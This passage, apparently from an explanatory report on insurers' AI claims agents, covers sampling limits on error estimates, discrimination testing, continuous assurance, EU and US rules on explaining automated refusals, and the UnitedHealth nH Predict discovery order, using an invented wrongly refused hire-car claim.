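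Insurers' evidence is probably weakest in the human review row. Imsirovic said that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop, and that most of this comes up in conversation, with little documentation. Imsirovic would want to see an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. A log can provide that example and also show how often people intervene, which is harder to cherry-pick. If handlers reviewed 500 letters and changed none, the insurer should also show how many errors they caught when some were planted as a test.

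For agents, Imsirovic would also look for tested permissions, logs that let the company reconstruct actions, and a way to stop the process and return it to a safe state. These are good requests because an examiner can ask for a demonstration. For example, the invented insurer could withdraw its agent's permission to refuse claims while the examiner watches, then show the next refusal waiting for a person.

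### How much a random sample can prove

The monthly review in the worked row covers 300 of 10,000 decisions. If the handlers find no errors, the true error rate could still be above zero. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper confidence limit, which is the error rate at which a review of this size would find no errors only 5% of the time.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that all 300 decisions are correct is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives:

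(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the size of the sample, which gives 1%. With two errors, the calculation has to add the chances of finding none, one or two:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ + 44,850p²(1 − p)²⁹⁸ = 0.05

The number 44,850 is the number of ways to choose two decisions out of 300. The solution is about 2.1%.

| Errors in 300 decisions | Error rate in the sample | Upper limit with 95% confidence | Wrong decisions a month at that limit |
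|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | about 160 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | about 210 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% | about 350 |

The agent could therefore be making nearly 100 wrong decisions a month even if the sample contains no errors. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1%, the insurer would have to check about 3,000 decisions and find no errors. It could combine samples from several months, but only if the agent, its documents and the mix of claims had stayed much the same.

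The sample would also have been a poor way to find the hire car fault. February had 28 affected claims, and a random sample of 300 would have had a more than 40% chance of missing them all. The nightly comparison checks every claim and would have found the first one. Sampling is best kept for questions that need human judgement.

These limits also assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers found and fixed only 39% of the hidden errors in an agent's code. If the handlers also caught only 39% of errors, a sample with no reported errors would put the true error rate below about 2.5%, not 1%.

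How the sample is drawn matters as much as its size. If the claims department chooses the 300 decisions, it may avoid messy ones without meaning to. An auditor should choose them at random from the payment and letter records rather than from the traces, because a sample of traces would miss any decision whose trace is missing. It is safer to draw the sample after the insurer has timestamped the month's log, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen records before they are timestamped.

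### Small groups need their own samples

An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose that 2% of the invented insurer's claims, or 200 a month, arrive in a language other than German. A random sample of 300 would include about six of them. If all six were correct, the upper limit for that group would be:

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

The agent could get more than a third of these claims wrong and the monthly report would still look fine. The insurer needs to sample this group separately. Because the group has only 200 claims a month, the insurer might review all of them for a while.

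It then has to weight the results. Suppose reviewers find 3 errors in 300 German-language claims (1%) and 12 in 150 others (8%). Adding them together gives 15 errors in 450, or 3.3%, which is far too high because the small group makes up a third of the sample but only 2% of the claims. The correct overall estimate is:

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 8% = 1.14%

The insurer should report the 8% as well as the 1.14%. A supervisor who saw only the overall figure would have no reason to ask about language.

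The insurer should choose the groups before looking at the results, because testing many groups produces false alarms, just as repeated drift tests do. A surprising result in one group is a reason to draw a new sample from that group. A motor insurer might examine claims with handwritten receipts, older policies and rare vehicle types, as well as groups of customers.

### Testing for unfair discrimination without recorded traits

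Exhibit C covers tests for unfair discrimination, which are harder when the insurer doesn't know which customers belong to which group. A motor insurer usually knows a customer's age but not their ethnicity or religion, and the GDPR sets strict conditions for collecting such data. The insurer can still test the agent in several ways.

The most direct test of whether a customer's apparent origin affects decisions is to replay each old claim twice, once with the original name and once with a name that suggests a different origin. The agent will probably make the same decision in most pairs, and those pairs provide no evidence of a difference. Suppose it decides differently in 18 pairs, refusing 14 claims only under the original name and 4 only under the substituted name. If the name had no effect, each of the 18 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would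 occur about 3% of the time. The result would be fairly strong evidence that the name matters.

But this test detects only the effect of the name. The agent might also respond to a postcode, a grammatical mistake in the claim form or an invoice from a hire company that mainly serves one community. The insurer can vary some of these too, but only if it has identified them as possible influences.

A second method estimates group membership from the customer's surname and address. It combines public statistics on surnames with figures on where each group lives:

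P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / total for all groups

Suppose 60% of people with a customer's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The customer's district is home to 1% of everyone in group A and 3% of everyone in group B. The products are 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for group A and 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for group B, so the customer has a 0.012 / (0.006 + 0.012) = 67% chance of belonging to group B. The insurer can count the customer as two-thirds of a person in group B and one-third of a person in group A when it calculates each group's refusal rate.

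U.S. researchers and regulators have used this method for years, and Colorado proposed a version for life insurers in a 2023 draft rule. It is much harder to use in countries such as France and Germany, whose censuses don't record ethnicity. It also produces sensitive guesses about real people, so an insurer would need legal advice before trying it.

When an insurer has to guess which group each customer belongs to, wrong guesses usually make a real difference in refusal rates look smaller. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, the agent refuses 20% of claims from A and 30% from B, and the insurer guesses correctly for 80% of the customers in each group. The refusal rate would be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28% for customers labelled B and 22% for those labelled A, so the measured gap would be six percentage points rather than ten. If wrong guesses are more common in areas with unusual claims,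 the gap could look larger than it is.

The third option is to ask customers their ethnicity. An independent organisation could collect voluntary answers, match them to decisions and return only group totals, so that the insurer never learns any individual's ethnicity. People who answer may differ from those who don't. The insurer would also need about 1,100 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 20% and 25%.

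None of these methods shows by itself that a difference is unfair. In this invented example, the agent refuses 16% of hire car claims from group A and 24% from group B:

| Policy | Refusals, group A | Refusals, group B | Share of group A | Share of group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 30% | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Full | 10% | 10% | 70% | 30% |
| All | 16% | 24% | 100% | 100% |

Within each type of policy, the two groups have the same refusal rate. The overall difference arises because more people in group B have the basic policy, so the supervisor should look at how the insurer sells its policies before blaming the claims agent.

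The same adjustment can also hide discrimination. If the insurer compared only customers with similar fraud scores, and the fraud model unfairly gave group B higher scores, the unfair difference would disappear from the comparison. An insurer should therefore report the unadjusted figures, the adjusted ones and its reason for each adjustment. Lawyers and the supervisor should judge whether the remaining difference breaks the law.

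### Whether continuous evidence is worth having

The best argument for continuous evidence is speed. An annual audit of the claims agent in January 2027 would have come after a full year of hire car refusals, whereas the nightly comparison would have detected the fault after one day. The accounting firm Deloitte has argued for years that automated checks of all transactions can find control failures earlier than periodic audits of samples. The argument is stronger for agents because a supplier's update can change them between audits.

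The argument is convincing for checks like the one on policy wordings, where software can compare two facts. It is weaker where someone has to judge whether a refusal was reasonable, because running that kind of check more often doesn't make it more accurate.

A more basic objection is that firms choose what to measure. Under Exhibit C, the insurer sets the criteria for high risk, so it could rate the claims agent "moderate" and leave it out. It could also report how quickly the agent pays but omit how often customers successfully challenge a refusal. A supervisor can reduce this problem by requiring a few measures from every insurer, such as the share of refusals overturned after a complaint, and by choosing some of the sampled cases itself. The supplement already allows regulators to set the materiality threshold and add questions.

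If every row on a dashboard is green, a board may also stop asking whether the rows cover the right things. Imsirovic considers a dashboard that "never changes anything" weak evidence, and would look for cases where the company adjusted a threshold, restricted a model or added human review. This is a good test, but an insurer could pass it with trivial changes, so the examiner should pick one failed check and follow it through to the repair and the repayments.

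Deloitte and other firms that sell assurance have an interest in promoting it, and the insurer under review normally pays them. An outside opinion can still be useful if its scope is clear. Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work, a practitioner can give "reasonable" assurance, a positive conclusion based on extensive tests, or "limited" assurance, which means roughly that less extensive work revealed nothing seriously wrong. A supervisor should also check whether the practitioner tested the controls over several months or only reviewed their design on one day. The firm that designed the controls shouldn't test them.

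Insurers worry about legal exposure too. A nightly report with 28 mismatches in February would be damaging in court if nobody had acted on it. The pilot states promised to keep insurers' answers confidential, but a customer's lawyer may still be able to demand the original records from the insurer. Some U.S. states, including Illinois, protect certain internal compliance audits from disclosure, though generally not the underlying facts. Giving records to a supervisor also creates another copy that someone could steal, and the NAIC had a cybersecurity incident in the summer of 2026.

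Commenters raised similar worries about a separate NAIC proposal to regulate outside suppliers of data and models for pricing and underwriting. They said confidentiality was uncertain and objected that suppliers would have to certify compliance they can't control. An insurer that depends on a supplier's evidence may therefore struggle to get it.

The exposure is a reason to write reports carefully and limit the personal data in them, but not to avoid looking for faults. The 28 customers would have been underpaid whether or not anyone counted them, and a fault the insurer finds in January costs much less to repair than one a court finds three years later.

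No insurer or supervisor appears to have published results showing whether continuous assurance of AI agents reduces wrong decisions. The NAIC's public updates describe how the pilot ran but not what examiners found at particular companies. An insurer could fill part of this gap by publishing how many faults each check found, how many customers those faults affected and how long the repairs took. A survey by California's insurance department on how insurers use and govern AI may provide some broader information. Insurers' answers are due on 30 December 2026 and will help the department decide whether to introduce further safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

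## Explaining a decision to the customer

The customer in the invented motor claim wants to know why the insurer refused €450 for a hire car. Error rates across thousands of claims may be enough for a supervisor, but they don't explain this refusal. The customer has the letter of 10 March 2026 but can't see the trace. How much more the insurer has to explain depends on the country and on whether a person took any real part in the decision.

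### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person express a view, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15 lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the company normally has a month to reply.

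These rules probably cover the invented refusal. Nobody approved the letter, and refusing money due under a contract affects the customer's legal position, though a lawyer could argue about whether €450 is significant enough.

Having an employee click "approve" might not change this. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. If the insurer's claims handlers almost always follow the agent's recommendation, a court could similarly treat the recommendation as an automated decision.

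The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text discussed among the member states appeared to drop that change, though that text was an early draft.

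### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22 of the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading judgment on what a company must explain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

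An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling thought the company had done enough. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court said CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges that produced the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check all this.

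The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not readily understand either. By the same reasoning, the insurer could not just give the hire car customer a printout of the trace.

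The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. This suits a scoring formula, but it could mislead the hire car customer. The faulty search did not use the renewal date, so the insurer could truthfully say that a different date would not have changed the result. The customer also needs to know that the date should have mattered, because it determines which policy wording applies.

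Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied access to information if it would reveal a trade secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a blanket rule. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An insurer might claim that its agent's instructions are a trade secret. It would have no reason to claim this about the hire car decision, because the clause that decided it is in the customer's own contract.

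### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. A person has this right when a company bases a decision on the output of such a system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

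Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If an underwriter uses an AI risk score to refuse someone life insurance after a real review, the GDPR right might not apply but Article 86 could. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, which may limit its practical effect, according to a piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), published by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must let people effectively challenge a decision. That goes further than the wording of Article 86 but is close to how the Court of Justice reads the GDPR.

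The motor claims agent is probably not high-risk, so its customers would have to rely on the GDPR.

Even for life and health insurers, the right's start date is uncertain. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium), gives it as 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus left this general date unchanged when it postponed the requirements for Annex III systems. The amended law, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX. On a literal reading, the right already applies. But the postponed parts contain the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before December 2027.

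### Reasons for refusing a claim in the United States

U.S. insurers have long had to give reasons for refusing a claim, whether a person or a program made the decision. Most states treat repeated failure to explain a denial promptly and reasonably as an unfair practice. California's claims regulations require the insurer to state every reason in writing, with the facts, the law and the policy provisions behind it, and to tell the customer that the state insurance department can review the denial. Federal rules for employers' health plans require specific reasons, the relevant plan provisions and a description of how to appeal.

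These rules help customers by requiring the insurer to name a clause, though they generally don't require it to describe how its software found that clause.

### From the trace to an explanation

To write an explanation that customers can use, the insurer has to leave out most of the trace and add facts from outside it. For the hire car, the steps would be:

1. **Select the facts that mattered.** The hire car invoice, the clause and the renewal date belong in the explanation. The repair price doesn't, because the customer isn't disputing the repair.
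2. **Check them by replay.** A fact that looks important may have had no effect. For the hire car, the replay confirmed that the old wording very probably caused the refusal.
3. **State the rule.** Quote the clause that the agent applied, with its version and date, and the clause that should have applied if it was different.
4. **Explain what would have changed the result.** For a correct refusal, this might be a missing receipt or a hire period that matched the repair dates. Telling customers that they should have bought a different policy a year ago doesn't help them with this claim.
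5. **Name a way to challenge it.** Give the name of someone with the authority to change the decision, the deadline, and an outside body such as an ombudsman.

A language model can draft the letter, but it should work from these checked facts, not from the agent's reasoning. Replays would cost too much for routine letters, which can instead rely on the comparison between the trace and the register, and describe what the agent used without saying what caused the result.

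### Two letters about the hire car

Suppose the customer complains on 24 March and the insurer replies on 7 April. Both of these replies are invented. An employee could base the first on the agent's own rationale, "The policy excludes hire cars. Refuse the €450":

> Dear customer,
>
> We have reviewed our decision of 10 March. Our system used your claim form, your invoices and the policy terms. It refused the €450 for your hire car because Section 6 of the policy excludes hire cars. The decision is consistent with that section, so we cannot change it.
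>
> If you disagree, you can reply to this letter.

The second uses the verified record:

> Dear customer, we were wrong to refuse the €450 for your hire car. We are paying it today, with interest. An automated system made the decision, and no employee reviewed it. The system used Section 6 of an old policy wording (version 7), which excludes hire cars. You renewed your policy on 1 February 2026, so version 8 applies to you, and it covers your hire car. We enclose both versions. When we ran the decision again with each wording, the system nearly always refused the hire car under version 7 and nearly always accepted it under version 8. If you lost more than €450, or think we have made another mistake, you can call Ms Berger, who can change this decision. You can also go to the insurance ombudsman or to court.

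The first letter accurately describes what the agent did. The agent considered those documents and gave that reason, and version 7 does exclude hire cars. If the employee asked for a longer explanation, the agent would describe the wrong clause in more detail, because its context contained no other wording. An employee can find the error only by comparing the version in the trace with the renewal date and the register.

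CK at least received a score that visibly contradicted the refusal, but a customer who receives the first letter sees no such contradiction and so has no obvious reason to doubt the letter. It might even satisfy much of a rule like California's, since it gives a reason and names a clause.

A careful customer could still find the error by looking up Section 6 in their own policy documents. Every refusal letter should therefore quote the clause in full, with its version and date, even when nobody has complained. This takes almost no extra work, and it would have given the hire car customer a good chance of spotting the error on 10 March.

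The customer's right to the €450 depends on version 8, and would be the same even if the replay had shown no effect. The insurer should pay as soon as it confirms the wording, and can add the explanation later.

### Repaying the customers who didn't complain

The insurer searched its traces and found about 80 customers with the same refusal, to whom it owes about €36,000 in total. If one in ten complains and the insurer repays only those customers, it pays eight people a total of €3,600 and keeps the €32,400 it owes the others.

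It should instead pay everyone without waiting for a request. A person should decide each claim again under the right wording, because the agent would still refuse about 6% of them and the hire costs will differ. Each customer then needs a letter like the second one, since an unexplained deposit of €450 might look like a mistake. Staff should keep checking the customer list against the payment ledger until every payment has arrived, because some people will have moved or closed their bank accounts.

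Customers who never hired a car because they were wrongly told they had no cover have no invoice for the insurer to reimburse. The insurer can write to those it finds in its enquiry records and invite them to claim other costs, such as taxi fares.

### Whether explanations improve people's judgement

An explanation can satisfy people without helping them to judge a decision. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Warren, Keane and Byrne asked 127 volunteers to predict the decisions of a simple AI system. Some saw counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result, some saw causal explanations, and some saw none. Those who saw counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those who saw none, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations. People still found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than causal ones and trusted them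 more.

More detail can also make errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and its workings were either visible or hidden. People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

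Other studies found that explanations encouraged people to accept wrong advice. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues gave people advice on insulin doses in a simulated diabetes task. Explaining the rule behind the advice slightly improved their understanding of the system. Explanations by rule and by example both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither improved their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues found something similar in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). People classified reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were, and explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

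Being able to contest a decision affects how fair people find it, separately from any explanation. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people loan decisions that varied in explanation, human oversight and the chance to appeal. Explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and a chance to appeal did the same for their rating of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight affected either rating.

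None of these experiments tested policyholders who stood to lose their own money, and they may read more carefully. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge a letter by customer satisfaction. The first hire car letter is short, clear and polite, and might score well on satisfaction.

An insurer could test its letters with invented claims, half of them wrongly refused, and count which refusals people challenge. Suppose people who get the standard letter challenge 20% of the wrong refusals and 20% of the right ones, while people who get a letter quoting the clause and its date challenge 60% of the wrong refusals and 25% of the right ones. The second letter would be much better because it helps people recognize which refusals are wrong. A letter that raised both figures to 60% would produce more complaints without helping people do this.

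### What a U.S. court has ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

If an explanation doesn't settle a dispute, a lawsuit can force the insurer to disclose much more. The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with about six million others in a database, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). nH Predict is not a language model agent, but it raises the same questions about who made a decision and on what basis.

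The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle at 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The estate and others sued in November 2023. UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The judge dismissed some of the lawsuit's claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims, so the case partly depends on whether they did. An insurer that promises human review therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers did.

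UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of disclosure to the named plaintiffs, and the court refused. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) set out in detail what the company had to produce:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The program | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions, and who developed it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
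| Policies and training | Procedures for claims at skilled nursing facilities since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it doesn't use the program |
| Oversight | Its AI review board's documents on the program, and the members' names | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Government investigations | Documents on its use of AI for claims for care after hospital | Investigations of unrelated matters |
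| Staff | Reviews, pay and discipline records for those who recommend such care, and names of those involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | Discipline records for all other employees |
| Money | Expected savings on care after hospital | General revenue and profit figures |

The starting date matters because UnitedHealth began using nH Predict only in July 2019, and the court wanted the plaintiffs to be able to compare UnitedHealth's practices before and after. An insurer that introduces an agent should therefore keep records of its earlier procedures and denial rates.

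The court let UnitedHealth withhold the program's rules and code because it wasn't persuaded they were relevant to these contract claims. In a dispute over the hire car, the rule the agent applied would be the central issue, so an insurer shouldn't assume it could withhold the search result.

Disclosure has been slow. The order allowed 21 days, but Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29* (2026) reported an extension for tens of thousands of documents. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota granted the defendants more time in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Later that month, its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for the case to proceed as a class action, and scheduled the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

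Those dates may move again. On 1 September, the judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the plaintiffs' experts until 14 October and asked both sides to propose new deadlines for other steps (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the company wrongly denied care.

Humana, which also used nH Predict, and Cigna face similar lawsuits. The complaint against Cigna alleges that its system let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A *Minute Order* (2026) from Judge Dale Drozd's court gave the plaintiffs until 15 October to request a class action and Cigna until 23 December to respond.

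### What a 90% reversal rate means

News reports often describe nH Predict as having a 90% error rate. Potter, a critic of the industry, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 denials might be mostly right or mostly wrong, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

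Potter gives broader figures for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the U.S. public health insurance for older people. In 2023 its insurers, with or without AI, denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care. Patients or doctors appealed about 12% of these denials, or 384,000, and won more than 80% of the appeals. So the insurers reversed at least 307,000 denials, about 9.6% of the total. These figures don't show how many of the 2.8 million denials that nobody appealed would have been reversed on appeal.

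### Figures an insurer could publish for all customers

Since 2026, a U.S. federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers and several other kinds of health plan to publish what share of requests for advance approval they granted, denied, and granted after an appeal, and how long they took to decide. The rule doesn't require them to separate decisions by software from decisions by people.

The invented motor insurer could publish figures for its agent every quarter. The most important addition would be a check of refusals that nobody challenged, since the insurer can't use appeals to measure errors in those. All the values below are invented.

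| Published figure | One quarter | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the agent decided | 30,000 | Easy claims can hide problems with difficult ones |
| Full or partial refusals | 2,400 (8% of claims) | A low rate may reflect simple claims |
| Refusals that customers challenged | 240 (10% of refusals) | A low rate may mean that complaining is difficult |
| Challenges that led to payment | 96 (40% of challenges) | Some customers may have supplied new evidence |
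| Unchallenged refusals found wrong in a random check | 18 of 300 (6%) | The reviewers may miss errors |
| Median time from finding an error to repayment | 12 days | Errors that nobody found don't count |

If 6% of the 2,160 unchallenged refusals were wrong, that would be about 130 customers, though the number could be anywhere from about 80 to 200 because the check covered only 300 refusals. Adding the 96 successful challenges brings the total to about 226 wrong refusals, or 9.4%, assuming that each successful challenge corrected an error. An insurer that published only reversals could truthfully report that it had overturned 4% of its refusals.

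The insurer should publish the same figures for claims that people decided, or readers can't tell whether the agent does better or worse. It should also break the figures down by the main types of claim, as long as each group is large enough that readers can't identify anyone.

A low reversal rate shouldn't become a target on its own, because the insurer could reach it by rejecting more appeals. An ombudsman's decisions are a useful check, since the insurer doesn't control them.

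The hire car customer can't learn from these averages whether the agent was right to refuse them. A public notice about the fault would help more. It could include the period when the agent used an old hire car clause (1 January 2026 until the repair), the number of customers affected and the number repaid, and instructions for claiming. Someone who took taxis in February because the agent wrongly told them they had no cover could then learn that the insurer may owe them money.
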